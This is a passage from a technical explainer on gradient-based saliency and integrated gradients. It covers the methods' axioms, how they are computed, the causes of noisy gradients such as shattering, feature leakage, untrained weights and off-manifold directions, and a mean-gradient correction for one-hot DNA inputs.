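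Their counterexample is again the product x1 · x2, now with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). Its scores are (1, −1), so x2 gets a negative score although it is 0 at both ends. This method satisfies all four axioms, but no average of monotone paths can produce its scores. The product never falls as either feature rises, so monotone paths give only scores of zero or more.

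Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline toward the input. For smooth functions, they prove that the methods satisfying this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds to f a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem, and then subtracts the linear part. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths do not run along kinks.

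Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the claim that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies the symmetry axiom. The axiom applies only when two features have the same value as each other in the input and also in the baseline. A method can therefore follow a straight line in those cases and a curved path in all others without violating the axiom. They call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines, but it disproves the uniqueness claim as originally stated.

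Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close this gap with affine scale invariance, meaning that scores do not depend on units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. Any input and baseline that differ in every feature can be rescaled to all ones and all zeros, so the path must have the same shape for every such pair. Between all zeros and all ones, all features start at the same value and end at the same value, so symmetry forces the path to be straight.

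Their other results do not assume a path at all. They use three further conditions:

- **Proportionality:** If f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, scores are proportional to feature values, like the 180 and 36 above.
- **Symmetric monotonicity:** If one feature's slope is nowhere greater than another's between baseline and input, its score per unit of movement is not greater either.
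- **Credit by exponent:** In a product of powers, each feature's share is proportional to its exponent. With a zero baseline, x1 gets 100/101 of the output of x1¹⁰⁰ · x2, whereas Shapley–Shubik gives it half.

| Conditions | IG is the only such method among |
|---|---|
| Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Single monotone path methods |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | All methods with a baseline |
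| Linearity, completeness, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity | All methods with a baseline |
| Credit by exponent, and scores that converge when polynomials (Taylor series) approximate f | All methods with a baseline, for analytic functions, which excludes most ReLU networks |

Sarpong and Commey write that each characterization fixes the path in advance, but even the one in the top row assumes only that the method follows a single monotone path. The conditions then imply that this path is a straight line. The theorems support IG only to the extent that a user wants these conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that a single best method exists. None of the conditions refers to the training data, so a method can satisfy them all and still accumulate gradients at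 inputs unlike any the network was trained on.

### Computing the scores

For most networks the integral has no convenient formula, so programs replace it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) · Σ_{k=1..m} ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

The procedure is:

1. Choose a baseline and a number of steps m.
2. Create the m inputs at α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1.
3. Compute the gradient of the chosen output at each of them.
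4. Average the gradients and multiply by x − x′, feature by feature.
5. Add up the scores and compare the total with f(x) − f(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calls usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They needed 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. The code on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog uses 50 by default. Each call takes more computation in a larger network, but the method does not need more calls when there are more features. Shapley–Shubik, by contrast, needs 10,000 calls for a single order of the pixels in a 100 × 100 image.

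Comparing the totals in the final step detects when m is too small. The exact scores satisfy completeness, so any gap between the total and f(x) − f(x′) is an error of the approximation. For the saturated function at x = 2, where the correct score is 1, the sum gives:

| Steps m | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 125 | 0.992 | 0.008 |

With one step and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients is the same as gradient × input and fails in the same way. More steps help because more of them land where the function is still rising. In the fireboat photograph, the probability flattened at 20% brightness, so only four of 20 evenly spaced steps fall in the range where it rises. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the change in the model's output between the baseline and the input, and to use more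 steps if the gap is too large.

A small gap does not prove that the individual scores are accurate, because errors can cancel. For example, ReLU(1 − x2) − ReLU(1 − x1), the difference of two saturated functions, is 0 at both the input (2, 2) and the baseline (0, 0). The correct scores are 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. A single step gives 0 for both, which also adds up to the right total. Five steps give 0.8 and −0.8, which exposes the error, so it is worth comparing the individual scores as well as their totals at two values of m.

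## Why gradients of trained networks are noisy on any input

Saturation can give an important feature a low score, but it does not explain why unimportant features get high scores or why a map changes when someone retrains the network. Both happen on ordinary photographs with no empty features. Researchers have proposed several causes in the architecture, the training and the data.

### Shattered gradients

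In a deep ReLU network, the slope can change erratically from one input to the next. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* by computing slopes at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Their networks took one number and returned one number, with 200 ReLUs per hidden layer and random, untrained weights. With one hidden layer, the slope drifted like a random walk, because ReLUs switch on one at a time as the input rises and each adds its own weight. With 24 layers, the slopes at neighboring points looked unrelated.

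Writing the slope as a sum over paths through the network shows why depth has this effect. Each path passes through one ReLU per layer and, if all of them are on, contributes the product of the weights along it. When the weights are random with a mean of zero, different paths are uncorrelated, so the slopes at two inputs are correlated only through the paths whose ReLUs are all on for both inputs.

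Suppose that half the ReLUs in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as if coin flips decided. In every layer, half of the ReLUs that are on for one input are then also on for the other. After L layers, the correlation between the two slopes is

(1/2)^L

which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decline. Many networks combine them with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and spread. The correlation then falls roughly as 1/(β√L), where β scales what each layer adds. For 100 layers, the exact calculation gives a correlation of 0.7 when β = 0.1 and 0.1 when β = 1.

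The theorems cover only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The theorems also concern pairs of inputs for which only a quarter of the ReLUs are active on both, whereas a photograph and a barely altered copy share far more active ReLUs. So the theory doesn't show how noisy a trained network's map should be, but Smilkov and colleagues measured fluctuations in a trained classifier, which shows that some of the effect remains.

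*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) uses the same sum over paths to study convolutional networks, with weather forecasting as the application. A small random change to the input changes which paths are open but not the weights. The highlighted areas then shift to nearby positions, so two maps can differ pixel by pixel while highlighting roughly the same region.

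### Kinks and pooling

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measured speckle in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* by splitting saliency maps into coarse and fine patterns and computing their average fineness, or expected frequency. Depth had little effect on it in their fairly shallow convolutional networks, which is some evidence that depth is not the main cause of speckle. Batch normalization added a lot of fine detail, which fits the theory of shattering. Balduzzi and colleagues found that without batch normalization, two inputs activate more and more of the same ReLUs in deeper layers, so the gradients at those inputs stay more alike.

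The shape of the activation function also mattered. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLU with softplus,

(1/k) · ln(1 + e^(kz))

a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as k grows. With k = 0.9, the expected frequency fell from 0.390 to 0.202 on their scale. The smoother networks were less accurate when trained to completion. The effect also did not carry over to vision transformers, which process images with attention instead of convolution. There, a network with GELU, another smooth function, scored slightly higher than one with ReLUs, at 0.248 against 0.239.

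*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traced the fine detail in gradients to max-pooling and to striding, in which a filter skips positions. On the backward pass, max-pooling sends the whole gradient to the position of the largest response and none to the rest of the window. This leaves a checkerboard pattern, while average-pooling spreads the gradient evenly. In ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the amount of fine detail jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so part of the fine detail does not depend on what the network learned.

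Researchers disagree about whether this detail is meaningful. Mehrpanah and colleagues treat it as a sign that the network relies on fine patterns, and warn that smoothing it away makes a map less faithful. Muzellec and colleagues consider it an artifact. They used the gradient to predict how small changes to the input would affect the output, and removing the fine detail hardly increased the error. Both views could be partly right if a network is sensitive to checkerboard-like changes that rarely occur in practice. The detail would then describe the function correctly but do little to explain a prediction.

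### Irrelevant features and RectGrad

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2019) attributes the noise to the forward pass. A ReLU passes on any positive value, whether or not it is relevant to the prediction. A patch of background can therefore get a nonzero gradient if it activates ReLUs in every layer, even when it has little effect on the prediction.

To test this, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 color photographs in ten classes. They covered the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixel values and trained a convolutional network on these images. The network's accuracy barely changed, but its saliency maps gave the patch nonzero scores.

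This evidence is weaker than it seems because every image had the same patch. Like x4 in the toy model, the patch never varied, so training did not determine how the output should respond to changes in it. The scores could be noise from changes that never occurred in the training data, rather than a sign that irrelevant but varying features pass through the network. Using a new random patch for each image would have distinguished between the two explanations.

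In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images and blocked intermediate-layer activations on either the object or the background. Blocking those on the object reduced the correct class's lead over the other classes much more than blocking those on the background. Yet the feature maps seemed to respond to background and object about equally often. The hypothesis depends on this observation, which the researchers made by eye and did not measure.

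Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, changes the backward pass. If a is a ReLU's output and R is again the backward signal, the rule is:

- **RectGrad:** pass R on if a · R > τ, otherwise pass 0.

With τ = 0, this is the guided backpropagation rule. Kim and colleagues instead set τ separately for each layer, usually at the 98th percentile of the products, so only about 2% of the signals get through. They then multiply the result by the input and drop negative scores.

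A method that discards this much will produce clean maps whatever caused the noise, so the maps' appearance does not support the hypothesis. Better evidence for RectGrad's usefulness comes from ranking the pixels, replacing the lowest-ranked ones with a constant, and retraining the network. Averaged over different amounts of removal, accuracy was about 66% with RectGrad's ranking, 56% with a random one and 55% with the saliency map's. A good ranking should lower accuracy when the highest-ranked pixels are removed instead, but RectGrad's average was 54%, only slightly below the 56% for random removal.

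### Variation between retrained networks

Even a map without speckle may depend on chance events during training. The 30 retrained classifiers of Woerl and colleagues, all copies of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59. Squaring this ratio of the shared part to the varying part shows how alike two copies are:

similarity = 0.59² / (0.59² + 1) ≈ 0.26

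A similarity of 1 means that two gradient maps have the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across three architectures and two datasets, the ratios ranged from 0.44 to 0.59, which correspond to similarities of 0.16 to 0.26.

To study the effect of architecture, the researchers trained 20 copies each of many small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The networks had one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. The ratio rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the network's width, as one would expect if the noise on many parallel paths averages out. Deeper networks had lower ratios, and adding ReLUs or max-pooling also lowered the ratio considerably.

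The most consistent networks were linear ones whose training problem has no separate local optima, so every run approaches the same solution. Linear networks with several layers lack this property and were noisier, which suggests that ReLUs are only part of the cause.

Smoothing the activation function did not solve the problem. Woerl and colleagues used softplus in VGG19, another standard image classifier, and the network's ratio on photographs was still only 0.585. Softplus can therefore make each map less grainy while the maps from retrained copies of the network still differ from one another.

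Other attribution methods varied too. For ResNet18 on the same photographs, the ratio was 0.695 for integrated gradients and 2.363 for Grad-CAM at the top layer. A high ratio does not prove that a method is good, because a method that only redrew the input would be perfectly consistent across copies.

Woerl and colleagues kept the training data fixed. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) instead trained networks on non-overlapping parts of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and found that the maps for the same test image differed. They also proved an upper bound on how much replacing one of n training examples can change a map. The bound is proportional to 1/(n − 1) and grows with the number of training steps. It requires either a smooth activation function or noise added to the weights during training, so it does not directly cover ordinary ReLU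 networks.

The problem also occurs with data other than images. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), feature importance scores differed greatly between networks trained with different random seeds. Changing the seed of the explanation method had a much smaller effect.

Averaging the maps of several independently trained networks reduces this variation. With n networks, the shared part stays the same and the random part shrinks by a factor of √n. Woerl and colleagues use this rule to calculate that 30 networks improve the ratio of the shared part to the random part 5.5-fold, which would raise it from 0.59 to about 3.2. Two such averages would have a similarity of about 0.91.

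The averaged gradient is also exactly the gradient of the networks' average logit, so it is a correct saliency map for the group as a whole, provided the gradients are averaged before taking absolute values. It suits a pathologist studying tumors better than a developer debugging one network, because averaging removes that network's peculiarities. It requires 30 training runs, whereas SmoothGrad needs only one trained network because it averages over altered copies of the input.

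### Feature leakage

Averaging cannot remove an error that is present in every copy. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) describes one such error and introduces a dataset, BlockMNIST, to demonstrate it. Each image consists of two 28 × 28 blocks, one above the other, in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block always contains the same square pattern and carries no information about the label.

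The trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the null block almost never changed their predictions. Even so, their gradients highlighted both blocks. This happened in a ResNet18 and in a fully connected network.

The researchers suspected that the gradient marked the null block because digits appear there in other images. They call this feature leakage. To test this, they built a second version of the dataset with the digit always in the top block. The gradients of networks trained on it highlighted only the digit. The null pattern had not changed, so it could not have caused the high scores.

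A smaller example shows how leakage arises. Each input has ten features. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and gives the label, and all the others are zero. A network can classify these inputs perfectly with a function proportional to

x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

On the input where only x3 is active, all five slopes are equal. Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have this property while separating the classes by the widest possible margin. A trained network with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved the same way.

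These slopes are correct, since a 1 in any of the five positions would raise the output. They mislead only readers who take them as a list of what contributed to this prediction. Multiplying them by the input would fix the small example because the other features are zero, but this does not work in general. In BlockMNIST, the null block is not blank, and integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also highlighted it.

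Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small changes chosen to cause as many errors as possible, largely removed the leakage. In the ten-feature example, the researchers allowed changes of up to 0.35 per feature. If x3 is 1, lowering all five features by 0.35 changes their sum from 1 to −0.75, so a network that adds them up gives the wrong answer. A network can still answer correctly by ignoring small values and responding only to large ones. Its slope is then close to zero at the four empty positions and large at x3, which is the pattern the researchers found. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

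Nobody knows for certain which pixels matter in real photographs, so Shah and colleagues compared networks retrained on only the highest-ranked pixels with networks retrained on only the lowest-ranked ones. When they kept 20% of the pixels and took the rankings from DenseNet121, another image classifier, the networks retrained on the highest-ranked pixels were about 5 percentage points less accurate than those retrained on the lowest-ranked. With rankings from an adversarially trained DenseNet121, they were about 15 points more accurate. Simple fully connected networks trained on photographs of house numbers gave useful rankings even without adversarial training.

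Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. It also changes the network, so it does not help someone who needs to explain a classifier already in use. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* extends this approach by also smoothing the network's feature maps.

### Do the initial weights matter?

Shah and colleagues also considered whether noisy gradients might be left over from the random initial weights. On four image datasets, they plotted each pixel's gradient before training against its gradient afterward. The two were uncorrelated, and the later gradients were at least ten times larger. They concluded that initialization has little effect on the final gradients, which seems to contradict the large differences that Woerl and colleagues found between retrained copies.

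Shah and colleagues compared each network with its own earlier state, which tests whether the initial gradient survives training, while Woerl and colleagues compared trained networks with one another, which tests whether the final gradient depends on random choices. A result can depend on its starting point without being correlated with it. For example, if s is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, s determines s², but their correlation is zero. The plots therefore rule out leftover initial gradients, but the initial weights may still influence which solution training reaches.

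The initialization noise that Woerl and colleagues describe also includes the effect of randomly selecting training examples at each step. When they gave all copies the same initial weights and left only this selection to chance, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830. The part that the maps shared rose from about 33% to 41% of their total squared size, so most of the variation remained even with identical initial weights. Shah and colleagues may be right that initialization is not the main cause, but their before-and-after plots could not show this.

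## Why the gradient at an empty feature is poorly determined

On a sparse input, most of the scores in a saliency map belong to empty features, those whose value is zero. These scores have all the problems that gradients have on ordinary photographs. They also have a problem of their own, because the training data may constrain the slope at an empty feature little or not at all.

### Weights that never train

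In a fully connected network, neuron j of the first layer receives

z_j = Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j

Let δ_j be the error signal at this neuron, meaning the slope of the training error with respect to z_j. By the chain rule, the slope of the error with respect to the weight w_ji is δ_j times x_i. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the weight by

Δw_ji = −η δ_j x_i

If x_i is zero in every training example, every update to its weight is zero, and the weight keeps its random starting value throughout training. Momentum and Adam, two common refinements of gradient descent, compute their steps from the same slopes, so they don't move the weight either. The 0.8 on x4 in the toy model is a starting value that training never changed.

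The slope of the output with respect to such a feature is

∂f/∂x_i = Σ_j s_j w_ji

where s_j is the signal that reaches neuron j on the backward pass, and is zero if the neuron is off. The later layers have learned the task, so the s_j are meaningful, but here they multiply random numbers. Different inputs switch on different neurons, so the leftover slope can even vary from one image to the next.

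Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated how large these slopes are. Their network has d inputs, one hidden layer of m neurons and no biases. Its hidden weights start as normal noise with variance 1/d, and its output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m. Suppose that ℓ features are always zero and that k neurons are active on a given input. The length of the gradient over the unused features, which is the square root of the sum of its squared slopes, then almost always lies between

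√(kℓ / 2md) and √(2kℓ / md)

For MNIST-sized images, with 65 of the 784 pixels always black and half the neurons active, the bounds are 0.14 and 0.29. Each bound holds with at least 98% probability, and neither depends on the number of training examples or training steps.

These slopes describe how the network really behaves. Melamed and colleagues prove that when the unused dimensions far outnumber the neurons, a fairly small change along a single direction outside the data can flip the prediction for any input.

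This result is consistent with the ten-feature example of Shah and colleagues, where five features are zero in every input and their theorem gives those five a slope of exactly zero. The theorem describes the limit of endless training, where the weights have grown so large that their random starting values are negligible by comparison. Real training stops much earlier, when those starting values can still affect the slope.

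Weight decay removes the leftover starting weights faster. It shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, so after T steps an untrained weight is (1 − ηλ)^T times its starting value. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 61% of it remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 100,000. Starting from smaller weights also helps. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions and divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors. With smaller starting weights, altering a prediction took larger changes outside the 32 dimensions but almost the same change inside them.

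### Rare, constant and shared features

A feature active in only a few training examples gets few updates, so its weight stays close to its starting value. The rare substructure that Baehrens and colleagues' gradients misranked is a likely example.

Language models provide evidence on a larger scale. Their input features are tokens, or word pieces, and a token's embedding is its list of first-layer weights. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for tokens that had hardly appeared in training. In OLMo, a model with public training data, the size of a token's embedding closely tracked how often the token had occurred. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each model's vocabulary, using prompts that would make the model repeat the token if it were an ordinary one, and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%.

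In GPT-J, which uses a vocabulary built for an earlier model, 200 of 999 candidates met this criterion, compared with 10 of 993 in GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary was built from its own training data. Across most models, under-trained tokens made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo tested predictions, not attributions, but a gradient with respect to one of these tokens passes through the same poorly trained weights.

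A feature with a constant value other than zero has a different problem. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) gives the usual normalization for MNIST, which subtracts 0.1307 from each pixel and divides the result by 0.3081. Black becomes c = −0.424, so the weight of an always-black pixel does train. The neuron, however, receives only the sum

c · w_ji + b_j

and no training example can show how to divide this sum between the weight and the bias. In plain gradient descent, the weight changes by c times as much as the bias, which adds c² times the bias's change to the sum. For 65 always-black pixels together, that is 65 × 0.424² ≈ 11.7 times the bias's change. These pixels therefore account for 92% of an offset that has nothing to do with any of them. All 65 weights also shift by the same amount, which can produce an even tint in the corners of a gradient map that looks like something the network learned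 about corners.

Convolutional networks break the argument about untrained weights because they use the same filter at every position. The update for a filter weight adds up contributions from the whole image:

Δw_i = −η Σ_p δ_p x_(p+i)

A corner pixel that is always black has no weight of its own, and the filter weights that act on it have trained on pixels elsewhere. The problem can return in two places:

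- **Input channels:** Filters have separate weights for each channel. If a channel is zero everywhere in every example, like a plane for a chess piece that never appears, its weights don't train.
- **Later layers:** If a fully connected layer follows the convolutions, it has separate weights for each position. Where the image is always blank, the feature maps are constant, so these weights are either untrained or confounded with a bias.

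Melamed and colleagues leave convolutions to future work, so nobody has derived comparable bounds for them there.

### Directions that real inputs never take

Slopes can be undetermined even if every feature varies. Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" occur equally often in each training document. Every update then changes their weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays at its random starting value. On an email that contains neither word, the gradient might be 1.3 for one and 0.7 for the other, although nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

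More generally, each update to a neuron's weights is a multiple of a training input, so without weight decay, any component of the weight vector orthogonal to all the training inputs keeps its initial value. In scikit-learn's example of 10,000 documents with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the documents span at most 10,000 dimensions, so at least 90,000 dimensions of every first-layer weight vector never change, even though each word occurs in some document. New emails will have components in some of those dimensions, so this affects real inputs as well as impossible ones.

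*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) shows how much freedom this leaves, using the example of a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. The expression 0.4 × income − taxes is then zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights, and therefore the gradient, become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes gender look almost irrelevant.

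Anders and colleagues also prove a more general result. If the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space, then for any target map there is a model that gives the same outputs on all the data and has nearly that map as its gradient. After rescaling, the mean squared error is at most d/D. To test this, they trained image classifiers to imitate the outputs of existing ones but produce attributions that displayed the number 42. The attributions scored around 0.8 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. These networks were built to mislead, so the experiment shows that the data permit such attributions, not that ordinary training produces them.

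In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues measured the gradients of classifiers trained in the usual way. The data manifold is the surface that real inputs occupy, and the tangent space at an input is the set of directions along that surface. For a handwritten digit, these directions include slanting the digit or thickening its strokes, but not lighting a single pixel in an empty corner.

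Nobody knows the exact manifold of real digits, so the researchers trained a generator on MNIST and used it to generate a new dataset, MNIST32. Ten numbers determine each 1,024-pixel image, so the manifold has ten dimensions and its tangent space can be computed. They then trained a convolutional classifier to over 99% accuracy, projected its gradients onto the tangent space, and divided each projection's length by the length of the full gradient.

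| Attribution on MNIST32 | Share of length along the manifold | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% |
| Gradient, standard training | 0.31 | 10% |
| Gradient × input, standard training | 0.40 | 16% |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 | 46% |

The right-hand column squares the average shares, so it is approximate, but it is easier to interpret because squared lengths add up. By this measure, about 90% of the standard gradient points off the manifold. The network is still about 11 times as sensitive, in squared terms, to a direction along the manifold as to a direction off it. The off-manifold part is larger because it has 1,014 directions, compared with ten along the manifold.

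The share started at the random level, rose quickly early in training, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also split attributions into the two parts and asked people which looked more structured. In 600 comparisons, participants chose the part along the manifold 580 times and the other part never. This supports the idea that much of the visible speckle is noise off the manifold. It doesn't show that the part along the manifold is a faithful explanation, since even a random direction within the tangent space looks structured.

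Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect this share to robustness. For a tiny random change u to the input, the output changes by about g · u, where g is the gradient. If the components of u are independent with variance σ², the average squared change is σ²‖g‖². Keeping only the off-manifold part of u gives σ²‖g_off‖². The ratio of the two is

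‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

which is exactly the off-manifold share of the squared gradient. A gradient therefore lies along the manifold if and only if the model barely responds to small changes that lead off it.

Ordinary training gives a model no reason to ignore changes that move an input off the data manifold. An ideal classifier would calculate each class's probability from how common the input is within that class. Off the manifold, the input never occurs in any class, so the calculation becomes zero divided by zero and the gradient has no correct value.

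Robust training discourages steep slopes off the data manifold because it penalizes large responses in every direction. The model needs its slopes along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but it can flatten the others without losing accuracy on real data. On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues found that classifiers with little or no robust training responded more to off-manifold changes than to changes along the manifold. As the penalty increased, the off-manifold response fell first, while the on-manifold response stayed roughly constant. With a stronger penalty, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

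For standard networks, this result differs from that of Bordt and colleagues, who found that gradients align with the manifold better than random vectors do on CIFAR-10 too. Both results may be correct, because the later experiment measured changes in probabilities over fixed-size steps, while the earlier one measured slopes of logits.

### Tiny changes and whole steps

For a feature that is either absent or present, people usually want to know what would happen if it were switched on. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny increase from zero, which can be very different:

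| Output as a function of one feature | Slope at 0 | Change from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5x − 5 · ReLU(x − 0.02) | 5 | 0.1 |
| x − 3 · ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 |

In the top row, the gradient is 0 despite the feature's effect because the ReLU doesn't switch on until x passes 0.5. In the middle row, the gradient is 50 times too large, and in the bottom row it has the wrong sign. If the feature is always 0 or 1 in the training data, the data can determine the right-hand column but not the slopes. With one-hot inputs, there is the added problem that no feature can change alone.

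The slope may also be undefined at zero. ReLU(x), for example, has a kink there, so software has to choose a slope by convention. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out that the computed gradient of ReLU at 0 is 0, although the output rises by 1 when x goes from 0 to 1. They studied networks that classify items such as scientific papers, using words and links that are either present or absent. They warn that the effect of switching on a feature can't be reliably predicted from its gradient, because the network may not be linear between 0 and 1.

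Setting each empty feature to 1 and rerunning the network would measure its effect directly, but like occlusion, this needs a separate forward pass for every feature.

### The largest of many noisy scores

A small error in each score becomes a serious problem when there are many empty features. Consider an input with ten active features and 990 empty ones, and suppose the scores of the empty features are pure noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability that one such score is below 3σ is 0.99865. The probability that all of them are is

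0.99865^990 ≈ 0.26

An active feature with a true score of 3σ therefore has a 74% chance of ranking below at least one empty feature. The largest of the 990 noise scores averages about 3.2σ, or about 3.4σ in a saliency map, where taking absolute values turns large negative scores into large positive ones.

| Empty features | Expected largest noise score | Empty features expected to outrank a signal of 2σ |
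|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.5σ | 2 |
| 990 | 3.2σ | 23 |
| 99,000 | 4.4σ | 2,250 |

The largest noise score grows slowly with the number of empty features. Removing half of the 990 empty features would lower it only from 3.2σ to about 3.0σ, whereas halving σ would halve it. But the number of false positives grows in proportion to the number of empty features. With 99,000 empty features, the 20 highest-scoring words could all be noise even if several words in the email had true scores of 3σ.

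The assumption of independent normal noise holds exactly for always-zero features whose weights started as independent normal draws. Each feature's slope is a sum of these draws weighted by the multipliers s_j, which are the same for every feature. In a convolutional network, neighboring pixels share weights, so their noise is correlated and the largest score tends to be smaller. Some empty features may also have high scores that reflect more than noise, because feature leakage makes their slopes informative about other inputs.

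A developer can estimate σ from features that are zero in every training example. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST with black coded as zero, the scores of the 65 always-black pixels cannot reflect anything the network learned about those pixels. The developer could measure the spread of these scores and distrust any score elsewhere less than three or four times as large. The noise at other pixels may be greater, because this estimate leaves out slopes along combinations of features that never occur and the difference between the effect of a tiny change and that of a whole step.

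## One-hot inputs such as DNA and text

DNA has no counterpart to MNIST's always-black corners, because every letter sooner or later occurs at every position. Training still leaves one direction at each position undetermined, because the four entries there always satisfy

xA + xC + xG + xT = 1

The points that satisfy this equation and have no negative entries form a simplex, here a tetrahedron with one corner for each letter. Each position in a real sequence is at one of the corners.

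Take any trained model and, for one position, add the term

c · (xA + xC + xG + xT − 1)

The term is zero on every real sequence, so it doesn't change any predictions, but it adds c to all four entries of the gradient at that position. Since c can be any number and can differ between positions, the saliency map of the new model could highlight any part of the sequence.

Random starting weights can have an effect similar to deliberately adding such a term. A first-layer filter might cover 19 positions, with four weights at each. The four inputs at a position always sum to 1, so plain gradient descent changes the sum of the four weights by the same amount at all 19 positions. The differences between these sums therefore keep their random starting values. This fits Majdandzic and colleagues' finding that gradients pointed further off the simplex in networks that started from larger random weights.

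### Subtracting the mean gradient

Majdandzic and colleagues remove the part of the gradient that points off the simplex. Let G = (GA, GC, GG, GT) be the gradient at one position. The unit vector perpendicular to the simplex is

n = ½ · (1, 1, 1, 1)

and the part of G that points along it is

(G · n) n = ¼ (GA + GC + GG + GT) · (1, 1, 1, 1) = μ · (1, 1, 1, 1)

where μ is the mean of the four entries. The correction therefore subtracts the mean gradient at each position:

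G_corrected = G − μ · (1, 1, 1, 1)

If the gradient is (0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6), subtracting the mean of 0.75 gives a corrected gradient of (0.15, −0.05, 0.05, −0.15). Adding a constant c to every entry also raises the mean by c, so the corrected gradient stays the same.

The raw entries seem to say that more of any letter would raise the output, but a position always holds exactly one letter. Only the differences between entries correspond to possible changes. Replacing A with C lowers one input by 1 and raises another by 1, so the gradient predicts a change of

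GC − GA = 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2

The correction does not change this difference. The predicted changes for G and T are −0.1 and −0.3. Mutating A lowers the prediction by 0.2 on average, and the corrected score of A is three quarters of that, or 0.15.

### Evidence for the correction

To test the correction against known answers, Majdandzic and colleagues generated 20,000 sequences of 200 letters and planted motifs in them. Each sequence in one class contained three to five motifs, drawn from those of five regulatory proteins. Motifs in the other class came from a pool that included 100 other motifs. They trained four types of convolutional network 50 times each, with different random starting weights, and compared the attributions with the planted motifs. The correction consistently improved saliency maps, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients (which averages integrated gradients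 over several reference inputs).

They also measured the angle between the gradient and the simplex, whose sine is |G · n| / ‖G‖. In the example above, the angle is about 82°, so the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the simplex. The table compares their results with the shares expected if the four entries were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero.

| Angle | Share of squared length off the simplex | Positions in each map | Expected for random gradients |
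|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30° | Over 25% | 20–40% | 39% |
| Above 45° | Over 50% | 10–20% | 18% |
| Above 60° | Over 75% | 5–15% | 6% |

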